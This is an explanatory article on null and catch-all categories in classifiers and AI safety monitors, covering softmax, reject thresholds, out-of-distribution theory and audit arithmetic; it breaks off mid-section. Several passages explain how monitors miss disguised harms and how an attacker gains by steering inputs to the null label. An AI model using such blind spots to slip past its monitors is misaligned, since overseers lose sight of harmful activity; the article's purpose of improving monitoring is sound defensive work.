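# Null and Catch-All Categories in Classifiers and Safety Monitors

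## What it means for a classifier to decline to match

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a message, and assigns it to a class from a fixed list. A null category is any output meaning that the input matches none of those classes. Designers call it "background", "other", "none of the above", "no finding" or "unknown", among other names. Many working systems have one, including the guard models and monitors that AI companies run around their language models for safety. Guard models screen prompts and answers for harmful content, while monitors read the activity of an AI system or its users and flag what needs review. Different mechanisms produce these null outputs, and the same name can refer to quite different findings.

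### Why some class always wins

Most classifiers that pick one class from a list end in a function called softmax. The network computes a raw score $o_j$ for each class $j$, and softmax turns the scores into shares:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_i \exp(o_i)}$$

The shares sum to one whatever the input is. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the premise behind this the closed-world assumption, which is that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) argues that this normalization is reasonable only if the classes cover every possibility.

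A guard model with three classes (fraud, weapons and self-harm) might receive a request for a soup recipe and assign those classes raw scores of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Class | Raw score | Exponential | Share without a null class | Share with a null class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1.0 | 2.72 | 54% | 11% |
| Weapons | 0.2 | 1.22 | 24% | 5% |
| Self-harm | 0.1 | 1.11 | 22% | 4% |
| Null | 3.0 | 20.09 | – | 80% |

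Without a null class, the classifier labels the recipe as fraud, at 54%. The recipe has nothing to do with fraud and scores only a little higher there than on the other two classes. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) explains that softmax measures the likelihood of a class relative to the other known classes. The absolute level of the scores therefore doesn't affect the result. Subtracting 6 from all three scores would make every match far weaker but leave the percentages unchanged.

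Adding a null class with a score of 3.0 cuts the probability of fraud to 11% without changing the fraud score. This only works if training has taught the network to give recipes a high null score. With a null score of 0, fraud would still be the most probable class, at 45% to null's 17%. A high null score also lowers the probability of fraud in real cases. Suppose a vaguely worded request for a phishing email gets a fraud score of 2.5, with the other two scores as before. Without a null class, fraud gets 84%. If the null score stays at 3.0, fraud gets 35% and null wins with 58%. Training should lower the null score on a prompt like that, but whether it does has to be tested.

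*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that giving the null class a large share of the probability forces every known class's probability down, but giving it a small share does not make any particular known class likely.

### Four ways to decline

The extra class in the example is a background class, which designers train on inputs that the system should ignore. Object detectors depend on one because most of the regions they examine contain no object of interest. Choosing the training examples is difficult. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) call an "anything else" class the most natural repair for a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. But they add that the examples in this class must share some structure and represent what the classifier will later encounter, which is often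 unrealistic. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the named classes.

A catch-all category instead covers inputs that belong to the domain but fit no named class. Medical billing has an unusually clear definition. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the US government's rules for coding diagnoses, reserve "other" codes for cases where the medical record gives detail that no specific code covers. The equivalent in a guard model would be "other harmful content", which, unlike a background class, would presumably raise an alarm.

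Both of these need a place in the design from the start. For a classifier that already exists, the usual retrofit is a rejection threshold, a cut-off below which the system discards its best match. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, write the rule this way, with $\pi_i(x)$ for the estimated probability of class $i$ and $t$ for the threshold:

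$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } \max_i \pi_i(x) < t \\ \arg\max_i \pi_i(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $t = 0.6$ the classifier gives the soup recipe no label, and with $t = 0.5$ it labels the recipe as fraud. (With three classes the top share is always at least a third, so a threshold under 33% rejects nothing.) A higher threshold rejects more inputs but should leave fewer errors among the remaining answers. The best setting depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection, which is the subject of Chow's rule.

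The remaining option is to drop softmax and give every class its own yes/no score, typically through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. "None" then means that no class scored high enough. Raw scores of −5.0, −5.8 and −5.9 would still give fraud 54% under softmax, but as sigmoids all three are below 1%. The radio-signal classifier works like this and flags a signal as unknown if no score passes a threshold, which someone has to set. *Towards Generalized Few-Shot Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) keeps softmax at test time to avoid setting a threshold. It puts two null classes, "background" and "unknown", into one softmax beside the named classes and picks the class with the largest share.

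### Three meanings of "no match"

Suppose the three-class guard returns null for three prompts: the soup recipe, a request for help stalking a former partner, and the fragment "how do I get it past them". The recipe contains nothing relevant. The stalking request contains something relevant, but no class on the guard's list covers it. The fragment could be about a surprise party or a bomb, and the guard cannot tell which. Only the fragment calls for abstention, which means declining to decide because the evidence is insufficient. A single null label does not distinguish these three cases.

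The diagnosis rules partly separate two of the meanings. In addition to "other" codes, they include "unspecified" codes for records with too little information to support a more specific code. Some categories have no "unspecified" code, however, and in those the "other specified" code may represent both.

A well-known medical dataset merges all three. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) labeled 108,948 chest X-rays by mining radiologists' reports for eight disease names. Images with none of the eight were labeled "Normal", which the paper describes as the background category. The paper says that a normal report mentions no disease of any kind, but in the classifier a row of eight zeros means only that none of the eight listed diseases is present. The mining program also discarded hedged mentions such as "suggesting obstructive lung disease", so an X-ray could be labeled "Normal"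 even when the radiologist suspected a disease.

"Normal" covered 84,312 images, or 77%. When Wang and colleagues later added six disease names and mined the reports again, the null group fell to 60,412 of 112,120 images, or 54%. The new names don't explain all of that drop, because some of the old labels grew too (atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, went from 5,789 images to 11,535). Still, it is hard to read either figure as a count of healthy chests. *CheXpert* (2019), a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, keeps more of the information by allowing each of 14 observations to be positive, negative or uncertain, and its "No Finding" label is meant to capture the absence of all pathologies.

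*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) draws a different distinction, between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the right answer, even with more training data, because the classes overlap or the model is too simple for the true pattern. Novelty rejection applies to inputs too unlike the training examples. These out-of-distribution inputs can come from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, gradual drift or deliberate attack, and are called "near" if they resemble a known class and "far" otherwise. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from classes absent in training.

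Conformal prediction measures how strange the input would look with each candidate label, compared with past examples, and keeps every label for which the pairing is not too strange. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues work with two classes, so the resulting set can contain zero, one or two labels. They treat an empty set as a novelty rejection, since neither label fits, and a two-label set as an ambiguity rejection, since both do.

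A threshold on the top softmax share cannot distinguish an input that fits no class from one that fits several. Consider a prompt that asks for a scam to pay for illegal guns, with scores of 4.0 for fraud, 4.0 for weapons and 0 for self-harm. Fraud and weapons get just under 50% each. At $t = 0.6$ the system rejects the prompt along with the soup recipe, although it should have flagged the prompt for both fraud and weapons. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) avoids this by testing separately for support (whether the input lies within the range of a class's training examples) and uniqueness (whether that class explains the input better than its rivals do).

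Li and colleagues raise the same objection to a large family of detection methods. Uncertainty about which label applies differs from uncertainty about whether any label applies. A cat-and-dog classifier may label an airplane with full confidence if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs. Conversely, image classifiers were markedly less certain about photographs with several correct labels, even though those photographs came from the same collection as the training data.

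Ambiguity and novelty correspond only loosely to the three meanings. "Cannot tell" is roughly ambiguity, and "relevant but unnamed" is roughly near novelty. "Nothing relevant here" may involve neither. For example, if a guard model was trained on ordinary chat that includes many recipes, null is the right class for a recipe, and the model can assign it with confidence.

Language models also confuse the different meanings of "Unknown". In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as an option to true/false questions, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. They then asked the models whether the model or the question was at fault. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models labeled the question unanswerable, though every question had a correct answer of true or false.

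### Counting the errors

A false alarm occurs when the system reports a named class that isn't present. A miss is a real case that the system fails to report. Suppose a guard checks 10,000 prompts, 50 of which are requests for help with fraud. It raises 100 fraud alarms, and 40 are correct. The base rate, the share of all inputs that are real cases, is 0.5%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 40%. Recall, the share of real cases that raise an alarm, is 80%.

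If adding a null class reduces the alarms to 45, of which 35 are correct, precision rises to 78% and recall falls to 70%. The team now has 50 fewer false alarms but misses 5 more frauds. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a missed fraud costs. A team that inspects only its alarms will never notice the 5 additional missed frauds.

Something similar happened to the labels in ChestX-ray8, which show that a null category can become less precise while most of the named classes improve. Wang and colleagues compared their label-mining program with MetaMap, an older tool, on reports that human annotators had labelled. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), precision rose from 0.32 to 0.90 with recall unchanged at 0.82. For masses, precision rose from 0.59 to 0.75 but recall fell from 0.67 to 0.40, a difference of about four cases among only 15 such reports. Precision for "Normal" fell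 from 0.93 to 0.87, so roughly one "Normal" label in eight was wrong.

### What happens after the null

Whether a null output is harmless or serious depends on what the surrounding system does with it. If the system discards the stalking request, nobody learns that the list has a gap. If it logs the request, an analyst may later find a cluster of similar ones and add a class. Review by a person, which Hendrickx and colleagues suggest for cases where a model is unsure, catches the problem sooner, but the reviewer must also read every unmatched recipe. If the system blocks whatever it cannot match, the null output becomes an alarm, and the soup recipe is again a false alarm.

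The consequences of a positive match also vary. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, and the company's next-most-capable model may answer most of the requests they block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for a narrow set of higher-risk requests, some of which the system blocks outright. A false alarm therefore leaves the user with a weaker answer or none, and users complain about this. After criticism of the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that people might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Misses seldom produce complaints, especially from users who got the answer they wanted.

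Later checks can sometimes correct a wrong null verdict. OpenAI uses both classifiers that can stop a GPT-5.6 answer during generation and systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would make clear. A null verdict on one message is then provisional, as long as the later check can still read the message.

### Two hypotheses

The case for null categories is that they remove false alarms. The strongest version of this hypothesis is that forced choice causes most false alarms. When the base rate is low, nearly every input belongs to no named class, and a classifier without a null category must misclassify all of those inputs. With a null category, they would no longer trigger alarms, while genuine cases would still score highest on a named class. If this is right, adding a null category should greatly increase precision and barely change recall.

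The case against null categories is that they hide real failures. The strongest version of this hypothesis is that a classifier chooses null wherever the evidence for the named classes is weak, as it is for new, rare and disguised harms. Annotators also label doubtful cases null, and the classifier learns to do the same in the next round of training. If nobody inspects the null outputs, the only visible change is a fall in alarms, which looks like progress. If this hypothesis is right, recall should drop, most of all for unfamiliar kinds of harm, and labeling a random sample of the null outputs by hand should reveal real cases.

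## What theory says about when to decline

Whether a null category mainly removes false alarms or mainly hides real cases depends on when the classifier declines to answer. An exact rule for when to decline has existed for decades for inputs that fall between known classes. There is also an exact rule for inputs unlike anything in the training data, but it contains a quantity that designers can only guess at.

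### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and declining costs $d$. If the most probable class has probability $p_{\max}$, answering with that class has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$, and no other class would be cheaper. Declining costs $d$ whatever the input is. The classifier should therefore decline when $d < 1 - p_{\max}$, or equivalently when

$$p_{\max} < 1 - d$$

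The rule is named after C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also gives a general relation between how often a system using the rule errs and how often it declines. Under Chow's rule, the right rejection threshold depends on how bad declining is compared with making an error. A threshold of 0.6, which rejects the soup recipe, is right if declining is 0.4 times as bad as an error.

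*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) notes that a negative penalty $d$ for declining would make the system reject everything, and a penalty above 1 would make it reject nothing. The upper limit is actually lower than 1. Because the top probability among $K$ classes can't fall below $1/K$, the rule never declines once $d$ reaches $1 - 1/K$, which is two-thirds for three classes.

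Assigning the same loss to every error doesn't suit safety work, where a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a transcript has a 10% chance of being fraud, and the losses are 20 for a missed fraud, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for human review. The expected loss is then 2 for ignoring the transcript, 0.9 for raising an alarm and 0.5 for review. Review has the lowest expected loss here, and at any fraud probability between 2.5% and 50%. A plain confidence threshold of 80% would have passed this transcript as "not fraud", because that label has a 90% probability.

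Chow's rule is also optimal only if the probabilities are correct. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. A team that sets $d = 0.1$ will accept those answers because 95% exceeds the 90% threshold. Each accepted answer then has an expected loss of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for declining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues prefer a method that sets the threshold using the classifier's measured true and false positive rates.

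### Why the rule misses novel inputs

Chow's rule has the same limitation as softmax, because the probabilities it uses only compare the known classes with one another. These probabilities can show that an input is ambiguous, but not how common similar inputs were in training. Hendrickx and colleagues make this point about discriminative models, including logistic regression, decision trees and standard neural networks. These models learn the probability of a label given an input, $P(Y \mid X)$, and most of them learn nothing about the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$. Models of $P(X, Y)$ can be used to reject both ambiguous and unusual inputs, but they are hard to fit when inputs have many features.

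Better calibration on familiar data doesn't fix this, and for some networks the problem gets worse as inputs move further from the training data. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) builds on a proof by Hein and colleagues about networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Far enough from the training data, each class score in such a network changes at a constant rate as the input moves further out. The class whose score rises fastest ends up with the highest score, and its softmax share approaches 100%. If two class scores rise by 0.3 and 0.1 per unit of distance, the first class has about 88% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at 50. Chow's rule therefore becomes less likely to decline as the input becomes less like the training data.

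(The proof applies to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, though Vernekar and colleagues argue that confident regions can also appear at moderate distances.)

The repair is to add a second term. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs at $x$, meaning roughly how common inputs like $x$ are among them, and let $q(x)$ be the density of unfamiliar ones. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) sets a cost $c_{\text{in}}$ for rejecting a familiar input, a cost $c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting an unfamiliar one, and gives misclassified familiar inputs the remaining weight, $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$. Comparing the cost of accepting with the cost of rejecting at each $x$ gives the rule. Decline when

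$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,(1 - p_{\max}) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

With $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, this reduces to Chow's rule. If $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ sum to 1, the first term vanishes and the rule depends only on the density ratio. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) arrives at the same form, a weighted sum of the risk of error and the density ratio.

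When $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.3$, an input with a top probability of 95% and a density ratio of 0.1 scores 0.055, and the system accepts it. If the ratio is 2 instead, the score is 0.625 and the system declines, although the classifier is just as confident. An input with a ratio of 0.1 but a top probability of only 50% scores 0.28, and the system declines it because its class is ambiguous.

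The trouble is $q(x)$. Nobody has a sample of the harms that will turn up next year.

### What a background class learns

A background class estimates the missing ratio from stand-in examples. Suppose background examples with density $q(x)$ make up a share $\pi$ of the training set, and examples of the known classes, with density $p(x)$, make up the rest. Among training examples that look like $x$, the share that comes from the background is

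$$\eta(x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1 - \pi)\, p(x)}$$

This is also the ideal output of the background class. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log$ of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the network outputs $s$ for background at $x$, the average loss there is $-\eta \log s - (1 - \eta)\log(1 - s)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $s = \eta$. This result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit them. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, caution that convergence to this ideal can be infinitely slow.

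Dividing $\eta$ by $1 - \eta$ separates the evidence from the training mix:

$$\frac{\eta(x)}{1 - \eta(x)} = \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} \cdot \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The ratio $q/p$ describes the input, and the factor $\pi/(1-\pi)$, chosen when the data was assembled, sets the threshold. For example, if a prompt's wording is four times as common among known harmful prompts as in the background, $q/p$ is 0.25.

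| Background share of training data | Ideal null probability for the same prompt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% |

Adding more harmless examples to reduce a guard's false alarms therefore also makes the guard more likely to label harmful prompts null, even if the new examples are unrelated to those prompts.

Having many named classes makes it even easier for null to win. At a 50% background share, the prompt is 80% likely to be harmful. If the guard has five harm classes and the prompt fits each equally well, each gets 16%, so null wins with 20%. The remedy is to compare null with the total probability of the named classes first, and only then decide which harm it is.

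Deployment rarely has the same mix as training. If background makes up a share $\pi'$ of real traffic, the correction is to add

$$\log\frac{\pi'}{1 - \pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

to the raw null score before softmax. For a guard with equal shares in training and 99.5% background in deployment, this comes to about 5.3. The prompt's null probability rises from 20% to 98%, which means that only about one in fifty such prompts is really harmful.

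An alarm is still the better choice at 2% if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving the guard uncorrected has the same effect, with these shares, as treating a miss as 199 times as bad as a false alarm. It seems better to correct the probabilities and then choose the alarm threshold openly. The correction assumes that only the mix has changed. If a new kind of harmless request appears or attackers change their wording, then $q$ or $p$ has changed, and adjusting the shares won't help.

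Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the mix does not change the ideal *ranking* of inputs by null score, since $\eta$ rises with $q/p$ for any $\pi$. So a guard that produces fewer false alarms and more misses after its designers add background data may be no better at telling the two groups apart. It may have the same ranking with a different cut-off, which the designers could have achieved by moving a threshold.

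### Other ways to use background examples

Designers can train a separate yes/no discriminator between familiar and background inputs instead of adding a class. They can also use a confidence loss, which keeps the original classes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them on background examples. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that, in the ideal case, the null output of a background class contains the same information as the discriminator, while the confidence loss and the top named-class probability of a network with a background class both mix that information with the classifier's certainty.

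Write $F$ for the chance that an input is familiar and $m$ for the top class probability given that it is. The top named-class probability in a network with a background class is $F m$. Under a confidence loss with $K$ classes, it is $F m + (1 - F)/K$. Two invented inputs to a three-class guard show the difference:

| Input | $F$ | $m$ | Null output | Top named class, background-class network | Top class, confidence loss |
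|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 90% | 50% | 10% | 45% | 48% |
| Perhaps novel, otherwise clear | 50% | 90% | 50% | 45% | 62% |

Only the null output singles out the input that may be novel. The top named-class probability gives both inputs the same score, and the confidence loss gives the possibly novel one the higher score.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the top named-class probability as the safest choice when the designer doesn't know what inputs will arrive, because it depends less on how well the background examples were chosen. That seems right for deciding whether to accept an answer, but a system should also record the null output separately to help explain why an input failed to match.

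In practice, the methods that used background examples performed about equally well. Across the image datasets in the study, they wrongly accepted 18–20% of unfamiliar images on average at a threshold that kept 95% of familiar ones, compared with 61% for a plain classifier. The choice of background examples can matter more. For instance, Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that rejecting inputs with a low $p(x)$ is equivalent to training a discriminator against uniform random noise, but learning to tell photographs of cats from noise teaches a network little about telling them from photographs of foxes.

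Vernekar and colleagues found a case where a confidence loss and an explicit reject class do give different results. They trained small networks on two clusters of points in a plane, with background points only in a thin ring around each cluster, and tested them on a much larger square. The confidence-loss network was highly confident about many points far from both clusters, while the network with a reject class rejected the distant points. Both methods worked when the background points covered the whole square.

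This doesn't contradict the equivalences, which assume background examples everywhere. Where $p$ and $q$ are both zero, the formula for $\eta$ is zero divided by zero, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Vernekar and colleagues say they can't guarantee that a reject class will extrapolate well.

### Open-space risk

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a way to measure this exposure. They call the region far from any known data "open space" and ask how much of it the classifier would still label as the class of interest. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier recognizes the class and 0 elsewhere. Let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains all the positive training examples along with $O$, the open space labeled positive. Open-space risk is then

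$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

or the fraction of the positively labeled region that lies in open space.

Suppose inputs are points on a line from −100 to 100, and all known fraud lies between 0 and 2. If a classifier labels everything above 0 as fraud, 98 of the 100 units it labels are open space, so its open-space risk is 0.98. Adding an upper limit at 3 lowers the risk to 1/3, because only 1 of the 3 remaining units is open space. Scheirer and colleagues do much the same with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a flat boundary. They add a second boundary on the other side of the known examples, then adjust both boundaries to minimize open-space risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training data.

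The weighting is necessary because a classifier that recognizes nothing beyond its exact training examples would have almost no open-space risk but would be useless. Scheirer and colleagues call their formula only one theoretical possibility. One weakness for monitoring is that it measures volume, so a large region that no input ever reaches counts for more than a small one where attackers are active. The formula also requires someone to decide what counts as "far".

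### What known data cannot teach

A more basic question is whether an algorithm could learn to reject everything outside the known classes, given enough data from those classes. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) address this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. Their strict definition of "learnable" requires one algorithm, trained only on known-class data, to get arbitrarily close to the best available classifier as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

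If those combinations include every possible one, no algorithm can do this. The proof requires only that the family of classifiers contain more than one way to divide familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The obstacle is that the two kinds of input can overlap. Suppose a guard's known data include many chemistry questions. Next year's unfamiliar inputs could be attacks that look just like those questions, or they could look like poetry. The training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same guard, but the best treatment of a chemistry question is different. Collecting more chemistry questions won't show which case applies.

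Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for known and unfamiliar inputs that never coincide, under three assumptions:

- For every input, at least one classifier in the family would reject it.
- There is no upper limit on how many distinct inputs a classifier in the family can accept.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

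Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet the last condition. A finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee learnability here, as it normally does in ordinary supervised learning, because unfamiliar inputs may fall in the gaps between training examples. A classifier that accepts everything in those gaps will accept the unfamiliar inputs, but if it rejects everything there, it will also reject ordinary inputs it hasn't seen before.

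The result has an exception when the set of possible inputs is finite, as it is for prompts of limited length, but the exception is of little practical use. Fang and colleagues show that, with one known class, learning in the finite case requires a family containing almost every possible way of dividing the inputs, and for text the number of ways is enormous.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is somewhat more hopeful. It allows any classifier and lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs doesn't alone guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection does become learnable if a gap of known minimum width separates the two groups. A simple algorithm accepts any input within that width of a training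 example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as the data grow. Detection is also learnable if the groups don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly enough.

The theory supports rejecting inputs far from the training data, but offers much less support for rejecting near ones unless the designer can justify an assumption about how they are distributed. This is a problem for safety monitors, because disguised harmful requests are designed to resemble ordinary ones. The theorems assume no unfamiliar examples in training, so they don't cover classifiers trained with a background class. But a background class only helps with inputs that resemble its examples, or where the network happens to extrapolate well. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

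### Inputs altered by an attacker

An attacker can also take an input that the classifier labels correctly and change it slightly until the label is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that flagging such an input as suspicious is hardly easier than classifying it correctly, if computing time is unlimited.

The theorem concerns a detector that labels an unaltered input correctly and, for every alteration up to a distance $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects. From any such detector one can build a classifier that never rejects and is right for every alteration up to $\epsilon/2$. The classifier copies the detector's label if there is one. Otherwise, it searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered input for a point that the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. The search always succeeds because the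 original input is within range and the detector accepts it. Any point it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original, so the detector's label for it is correct by assumption.

A converse construction turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$, so rejection can at most double the distance at which robustness is possible. The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so the theorem doesn't yield a usable classifier, and it doesn't rule out detectors that gain from computational shortcuts. Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at a distance of 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 image set would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known classifier reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust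 than the state of the art, and later attacks completely broke many of them.

The theorem counts every rejection of an altered input as a success for the defender. This assumption suits a system that blocks rejected inputs or sends them to a person. But in a monitor where null means "no alarm", an attacker who gets a null label has succeeded, so a null category gives the attacker another label to aim for.

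### A monitor with a million transcripts

A hypothetical monitor illustrates these trade-offs at a low base rate. It reads 1,000,000 transcripts a day, of which 100 are real incidents. The first version has no null category, so it must assign every transcript to one of several classes of ordinary use or of incident, and it sometimes labels transcripts that fit no class as incidents. The second version replaces the ordinary-use classes with a single null category.

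| | Without a null category | With a null category |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents caught | 90 | 80 |
| Incidents missed | 10 | 20 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| False alarms per day | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 7.4% |

The null category removes about 9,000 false alarms and adds 10 misses, so it is worth using if a miss is less than 900 times as bad as a false alarm. The staff who read the alarms will notice a large improvement, since one alarm in 14 is now real, compared with one in 112 before.

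They won't notice the misses. The 20 missed incidents lie among some 999,000 null labels, about one in 50,000. If a reviewer checks $n$ null labels at random, the chance of finding at least one miss is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20}{999{,}000}\right)^n$$

which reaches 95% at about 150,000 checks. (Never drawing the same transcript twice reduces this to about 139,000.) At a minute per check, 150,000 checks take 2,500 hours. Reading the 9,000 false alarms that the null category removed would have taken 150.

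A smaller audit can be badly misleading. If 300 incidents had been labeled null, three times as many as really occur in a day, a team that checked 10,000 null labels would still have about a 5% chance of finding none of them.

Splitting the null label in two, if the split works, lets an audit find misses with far fewer checks. The monitor would report "nothing relevant" for transcripts that resemble its background examples and "unfamiliar" for those that resemble nothing in training. Suppose 2,000 transcripts are labeled "unfamiliar", including 15 of the 20 misses. Then 200 random checks of these transcripts find 1.5 misses on average, and about 360 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The team could even read all 2,000. With the alarms, the team would then read about 3,080 transcripts a day and catch 95 of the 100 incidents, more than the monitor without a null category caught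 with 10,000 alarms.

This example depends on 15 of the 20 missed incidents being recognizably unfamiliar, and the learnability results don't guarantee that in general. If most of the missed incidents look like ordinary use, "unfamiliar" might hold only 2 of them. The same 200 checks would then find 0.2 missed incidents on average, and the other 18 would be somewhere among the 997,000 transcripts marked "nothing relevant".

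## Experiments on classifiers given unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have mostly used photographs to study how often classifiers detect that an input is unfamiliar. Image collections have many classes, so an experimenter can hold some back, train a network on the rest and test it on both.

Many of these experiments compare methods at a fixed false-alarm rate. The experimenter raises the rejection threshold until, say, only 1% of unfamiliar images get a class name, then measures the share of familiar images the network still names correctly. Low false-alarm rates matter most for monitoring. In the monitor with a million transcripts, a 1% rate meant about 10,000 false alarms a day.

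### OpenMax

The simplest method is to threshold the top softmax share. Bendale and Boult objected in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) that this rejects uncertain inputs, while only a small fraction of inputs from unknown classes make a network uncertain. They also saw a limit to training an "other" class, since nobody can collect examples of every unknown object. Their alternative, OpenMax, works on an existing network and needs no background examples for training, though its settings do require a sample of unfamiliar images:

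1. For each class, average the raw scores of the training images that the network classified correctly. This gives a typical pattern. Hammerhead sharks, for instance, also score highly on other sharks but not on baseballs.
2. Measure how far those images lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, use these distributions to estimate how likely it is to be an outlier from each of its top-scoring classes.
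4. Take a corresponding fraction off each of those raw scores, and give the total to a new "unknown" class.
5. Apply softmax to all the scores. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning share is below a threshold.

Suppose a three-class guard gives a prompt raw scores of 8 for fraud, 2 for weapons and 1 for self-harm. Softmax alone would give fraud a probability of 99.7%. Now suppose OpenMax adjusts only the top score, and the prompt has a 90% chance of being an outlier from fraud. OpenMax moves 90% of fraud's score to "unknown", which leaves fraud with 0.8 and gives "unknown" 7.2. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 99%. If the outlier chance were 10%, the two scores would swap and fraud would have the 99%.

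Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 15,000 photographs from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look like nothing recognizable to people but which networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It should do well on fooling images, because whoever builds one raises a single class score without adjusting the scores of related classes. An unknown species of shark is harder, because its pattern of class scores may be too close to a known shark's for OpenMax to reject it.

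### Losses that make the network unsure

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, kept the background examples but dropped the background class. They argue that a background class requires the features of every unknown input (the numbers from which the network's last layer computes the class scores) to fall in one region, even if some of those inputs look like a known class and others resemble none.

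Their entropic open-set loss is a version of the confidence loss described earlier. Write $S_k(x)$ for the softmax share of class $k$ and $K$ for the number of known classes. An example of known class $k$ has the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $J_E(x) = -\log S_k(x)$. For a background example, the loss is the average of that quantity over all the known classes:

$$J_E(x) = -\frac{\log S_1(x) + \log S_2(x) + \dots + \log S_K(x)}{K}$$

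The loss on a background example is the average negative log probability across the classes, which is smallest when the probabilities are equal. With three classes, the loss is 1.10 for equal probabilities and 1.61 for probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. After training, a threshold on the highest probability can reject such inputs.

The objectosphere loss adds a condition on the features. If the last layer has no constant terms, each class score is a weighted sum of the features $F(x)$. When all the features are zero, every score is zero and the shares are equal. The entropic loss therefore tends to shrink the features of background examples, but it doesn't have to. A long feature vector can also produce equal scores if it is at right angles to every class's weights, and a small change to the input could then upset the balance. Nor does the entropic loss force known examples to have long feature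 vectors. The objectosphere loss handles both problems:

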